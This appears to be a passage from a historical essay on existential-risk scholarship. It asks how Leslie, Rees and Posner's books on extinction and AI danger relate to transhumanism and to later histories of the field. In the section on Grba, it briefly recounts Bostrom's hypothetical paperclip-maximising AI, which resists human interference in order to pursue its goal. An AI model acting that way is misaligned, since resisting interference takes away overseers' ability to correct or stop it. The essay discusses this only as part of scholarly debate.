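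Price's rule can't settle whether AI or engineered disease should come first, because both meet it. Suppose that AI has a 1% chance of ending civilisation and engineered disease has a 0.1% chance. If £10 million would reduce the danger from AI by a hundredth or the danger from disease by a tenth, either use lowers the total risk by 0.01 percentage points. If vaccines were slightly better, or research on controlling machines slightly less promising, the money should go to disease. Rees could therefore accept Price's rule and still put biology first. He had applied similar reasoning to extreme risks in general when he told the Templeton interviewer that reducing the probability of such a catastrophe by one part in a thousand would more than justify the centre's work.

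## How historians of existential risk have placed the three books

Most historians of existential risk have also worked in the field. In 2009 Bostrom put the books by Leslie, Rees and Posner at the centre of a very small literature. Later writers usually mention Rees, often omit Leslie and almost always omit Posner. Those who explain where the fear of AI came from usually name people other than these three.

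### Bostrom's "three serious books"

In *The Future of Humanity*, a chapter in a 2009 companion to the philosophy of technology, Bostrom complained that scholars had neglected existential risks. He counted "three serious books and one major paper" on them, the paper being his own. He reported that Leslie put the risk of extinction within five centuries at 30%, that Rees gave even odds for the twenty-first century, and that Posner called the risk "significant". Bostrom himself thought it would be misguided to put the risk for this century below 25%.

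Two of these estimates had changed when they were repeated, in ways that make the estimates look more alike than they were. Rees had given even odds that our present civilisation would survive, but Bostrom presented them as the odds that "we shall survive". Bostrom's own figure of 25% had no time limit when he first gave it in 2002.

Bostrom found it unsettling that people who had studied the subject seemed to agree. He admitted that the agreement might reflect publication bias, since someone who thinks the danger is severe is more likely to write a book about it. The authors had also influenced one another. Posner quoted Rees, Bostrom had learned from Leslie, and Rees had considered the doomsday argument that raised Leslie's figure.

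Bostrom quoted no odds for AI from any of the books. He cited Yudkowsky on the danger from superintelligent machines, and Vinge and Moravec on their arrival and possible dominance. He knew all three books, so he evidently valued them as evidence that the total danger was large, not as sources on AI. But he may just have preferred to cite the most detailed analysis.

### A scientist's warning or a transhumanist's

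Beard and Torres name Leslie and Rees as the most notable contributors to the foundation of existential risk studies, but they date the unified field from Bostrom's 2002 paper. They give two reasons. The first, that earlier work tended to concentrate on particular threats while Bostrom considered the whole range, is unconvincing, because Leslie had published a broad classification of dangers six years earlier and Bostrom seems to have worked from it. The second, that Bostrom looked beyond extinction and collapse to the loss of humanity's potential, is better. Leslie and Rees both hoped for a long future in space, but neither defined catastrophe as the loss of that future.

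Beard and Torres place Rees among the "concerned scientists", a tradition they trace largely to the physicists who campaigned against nuclear weapons after 1945. Rees knew and admired some of those physicists, so the label suits him. He is less typical in that he was an astronomer writing about viruses and computers, whereas Beard and Torres describe scientists who worried about developments in their own fields.

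The label implies that Rees came to AI risk by a route other than transhumanism. According to Beard and Torres, scientists had identified threats from AI, biological weapons, nanotechnology and physics experiments by the early 2000s, and Rees explored them all. They cite Good for AI and Drexler for nanotechnology, but connect Bostrom's warning with Yudkowsky. On this account, Rees and Bostrom came to the same danger through different sources at about the same time. But the citation of Good shows only that he published before Rees, not that Rees had read him.

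Beard and Torres credit Leslie and Rees with specific ideas that later scholars returned to, and these ideas concern people more than machines. They believe that Rees originated the distinction between terror and error, and they praise Leslie for noticing that doctrines such as negative utilitarianism can be dangerous. They think Bostrom lost this interest in ideology in 2002 because transhumanists were so preoccupied with technology. Leslie's fear of replacement involves both ideology and technology, but Beard and Torres do not mention it.

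They do not mention Posner, even in their notes. They sort the field's history into novelists, concerned scientists, transhumanists, effective altruists (who try to work out how to do the most good) and a recent group who study how failures spread through complex systems. Posner, a judge doing cost-benefit analysis, fits none of these groups neatly. He comes closest to the last, which drew partly on public policy, but he published about ten years before it formed.

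Rees also belongs to that group. In 2018 he and five Cambridge colleagues proposed classifying global catastrophes by the critical systems they damage, how the damage spreads and the failure to prevent it. He was therefore active both before and after the period that Beard and Torres consider most transhumanist. Beard, who edited a book with Rees in 2023, was probably more likely to overlook Posner, a judge, than a colleague.

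### Histories of AI safety

That 2023 book contains the history of AI safety by Burden et al., who mention Rees once, as a sceptic, and don't mention Leslie or Posner. In *Our Final Century*, Rees placed Vinge and Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond)" of the visionary fringe and compared belief in a coming singularity to belief in the Rapture, when some Christians expect God to take the faithful up to heaven.

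These remarks are better evidence of what Rees had read than anything in his prologue. He knew of Vinge's and Kurzweil's ideas by 2003, so he was aware of the writers transhumanists admired when he wrote about superintelligent machines. He did not share their confidence, and seems to have accepted that such a machine was possible while rejecting much of what they expected to follow.

Burden et al. begin with Turing and Good, continue through Vinge and Kurzweil, and say more rigorous work began in the 2000s, when Yudkowsky and Bostrom became prominent. Their main subject is alignment, or getting a system to act on somebody's values. Leslie's scenario of voluntary replacement and Posner's scenario of a robot army have little to do with alignment, and neither man offered a technical idea that researchers could develop.

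Their absence is therefore some evidence that they had little influence on AI safety research. It is much weaker evidence about whether they recognised the danger independently, because a historian who traces the ideas behind today's research will naturally leave out someone who had a similar idea but no followers. Lack of space only partly explains the omission, since Burden et al. included *The Ignorance Explosion*, a 1974 article by J. Lukasiewicz that expressed the fear that machines would make humans redundant. They could have discussed Leslie's third computer danger alongside it.

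Fiction may have anticipated the control problem too. In a note, Beard and Torres credit Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) with the first mention of autonomous machines causing human extinction because their values are misaligned. An author who described the problem in the 1990s could therefore have learned of it from science fiction, so knowing about it would not prove contact with transhumanists.

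### Histories of the idea of extinction

Thomas Moynihan goes back much further in *X-Risk: How Humanity Discovered Its Own Extinction* (2020). *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, an article accompanying a Hear This Idea podcast interview, summarises his argument. For most of Western history, people assumed that whatever made the world valuable could never disappear from it. Even a religious apocalypse had a purpose and usually an afterlife, whereas extinction would have neither. From the Enlightenment onwards, people gradually realised that humanity could die out, that this would be a terrible loss and that they might be able to prevent it.

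The article ends with a timeline taken largely from Moynihan's book. It includes Good's paper, Drexler's *Engines of Creation* and Bostrom's definition of existential risk, but none of the three surveys. The timeline is only a rough guide, since it dates Bostrom's definition to 2003 instead of 2002 and puts the doomsday argument about ten years earlier than Leslie did. Moynihan's book may still discuss the surveys, and leaving them out of a short list would be reasonable because the realisations he traces were well established by 1996.

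Moynihan's history still helps to explain Leslie and Rees. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked why we see no sign of aliens in such a vast universe. If there are none, human extinction might leave the whole galaxy without intelligent life. That possibility gives Leslie and Rees a reason to care about extinction that is independent of transhumanism, but not a reason to include computers among its causes.

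The last entry in the timeline is *The Precipice* (2020) by the philosopher Toby Ord, who gave AI its own probability, which Leslie, Rees and Posner had not done. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within 100 years at about one in six. More than half of that risk came from AI whose goals conflict with ours, which he put at one in ten, compared with one in 30 for engineered pandemics.

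Torres also wrote *Human Extinction* (2024), a long history of the idea from the ancient Greeks to modern work on existential risk. Its subtitle, *A History of the Science and Ethics of Annihilation*, closely resembles Leslie's, *The Science and Ethics of Human Extinction*. The first part covers changing "existential moods" and the second covers the ethics of extinction. No chapter title names AI or any other single technology, which suits a history of attitudes better than a catalogue of dangers.

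In *Elites Against Extinction*, a review of Moynihan's book, Harper (2021) offers a rival history and objects that the word "eugenics" never appears in the book's 424 pages. Harper traces modern anxiety about extinction to British eugenicists of the early twentieth century, who feared that civilisation would decay unless society controlled human reproduction. In 1936, for example, the biologist Julian Huxley warned that humanity would gradually destroy itself if it did not adopt eugenics. Harper credits the present field largely to Bostrom and his associates, and calls Rees one of its "acolytes".

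Parts of this account do not fit the dates. Harper presents Bostrom's 1999 defence of the doomsday argument as the sign that extinction was being taken seriously again, but Leslie had defended the argument at book length three years earlier. Rees published his survey two years before Bostrom founded his Oxford institute. The word "acolyte" fits Rees somewhat better after 2012, when he began to describe AI in terms close to Bostrom's.

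The eugenicists Harper quotes also feared biological decline, not machines, so they are an unlikely source for the passages on AI. Posner hardly followed them either, since he thought that radically improving humans might amount to making them extinct.

### Science fiction, religion and transhumanism

Dejan Grba, an artist and scholar in Belgrade, attacks the fear of superintelligence more broadly. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba 2025), a conference paper posted online in February 2026, traces speculation about AI to science fiction, religious longing, transhumanism and the interests of technology companies. Grba argues that Moravec, Kurzweil and Vinge turned Good's intelligence explosion into something like a prophecy of the end times, and that we could often replace "superintelligence" in such stories with "magic", "miracle" or "deity" without changing their meaning.

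Grba names Rees in a note as an influential scholar of existential risk, but does not mention Leslie or Posner. The explanation fits the three of them unevenly:

- **Science fiction** suits Posner best, since he borrowed his picture of robot rule from *The Matrix*.
- **Religion** seems to suit Leslie, who came to the subject through the philosophy of religion. But he was not looking forward to salvation by computer.
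- **Transhumanism** suits Rees in one respect, because he welcomed the prospect of posthuman life. However, he had compared the singularity to the Rapture more than twenty years before Grba made a similar criticism.
- **Corporate interests** explain none of the books. Technology entrepreneurs later paid for much of the research on existential risk, including work at Rees's centre, but the three authors had published before that money arrived.

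Grba's account can therefore explain some of the images the authors used, and why AI later received so much attention and funding. It less easily explains why people who distrusted the prophecy, or disliked the promised future, still thought the danger worth listing.

Even a complete account of where the fear came from would not show that it was mistaken. One of Grba's more direct objections is that a program built to pursue a fixed goal has no reason to adopt domination as its ultimate purpose. Bostrom's argument does not require it to, because the machine would seek control only as a means to its goal. Burden et al. describe his example of a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible, which would resist interference because interference would mean fewer paperclips.

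Grba also objects that nobody can predict superintelligence without a precise definition of intelligence. The lack of a definition makes forecasting harder, but people can judge what a machine can do without agreeing on one. By 2023, Burden et al. were already describing language models as approaching general-purpose systems.

### What borrowing from Moravec, Drexler or Kurzweil proves

Leslie knew Moravec's work and used Drexler's term "grey goo", and Rees knew Kurzweil's and Vinge's predictions. If reading these writers makes an author dependent on transhumanism, neither Leslie nor Rees was independent of it.

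There is a good case that it does. Moravec worked at a university, but so did Bostrom, a committed transhumanist. Moravec also thought humanity might transform itself into something new, which is close to the transhumanist programme whether or not he belonged to any of its networks. His hopes may have affected his forecasts. Someone who longs for thinking machines may make optimistic assumptions about how soon they will arrive, and an author who repeats the predicted date also adopts the assumptions behind it.

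The first argument against this view is that Drexler published *Engines of Creation* in 1986 and Moravec published *Mind Children* in 1988, when the transhumanist community was only beginning to form. Harvard University Press published Moravec's book, so Leslie could have found it in a university library even if that community had never existed. Beard and Torres cite Drexler beside Good as a source of scientific warnings, and even Grba calls Moravec a robotics pioneer. Moravec later became popular among transhumanists, but an engineer with no interest in transhumanism could still check his calculation comparing the retina with a computer.

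Beard and Torres class Kurzweil with the singularitarians, who believed that the singularity would be good and that people should help bring it about. Yet the passage in his book that most disturbed Joy was by Kaczynski, who hated modern technology. A reader could therefore take an argument from Kurzweil's book that was made by an opponent of technology, and a footnote naming Kurzweil would not show this.

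Leslie adopted the enthusiasts' forecast but did not share their hopes, so he is a counterexample to any critic's claim that people fear AI only because they first hoped for a transhumanist future.

Borrowing matters more to a reader who wants to know how many people reached the same conclusion independently. Suppose the reader gives the danger a 10% probability and thinks a careful author is three times as likely to warn of it if it is real than if it is not. Three authors who had each investigated it independently would raise the probability to 75%. If all three had just trusted Moravec, they would count as one and raise it only to 25%, whether or not Moravec had ever met a transhumanist.
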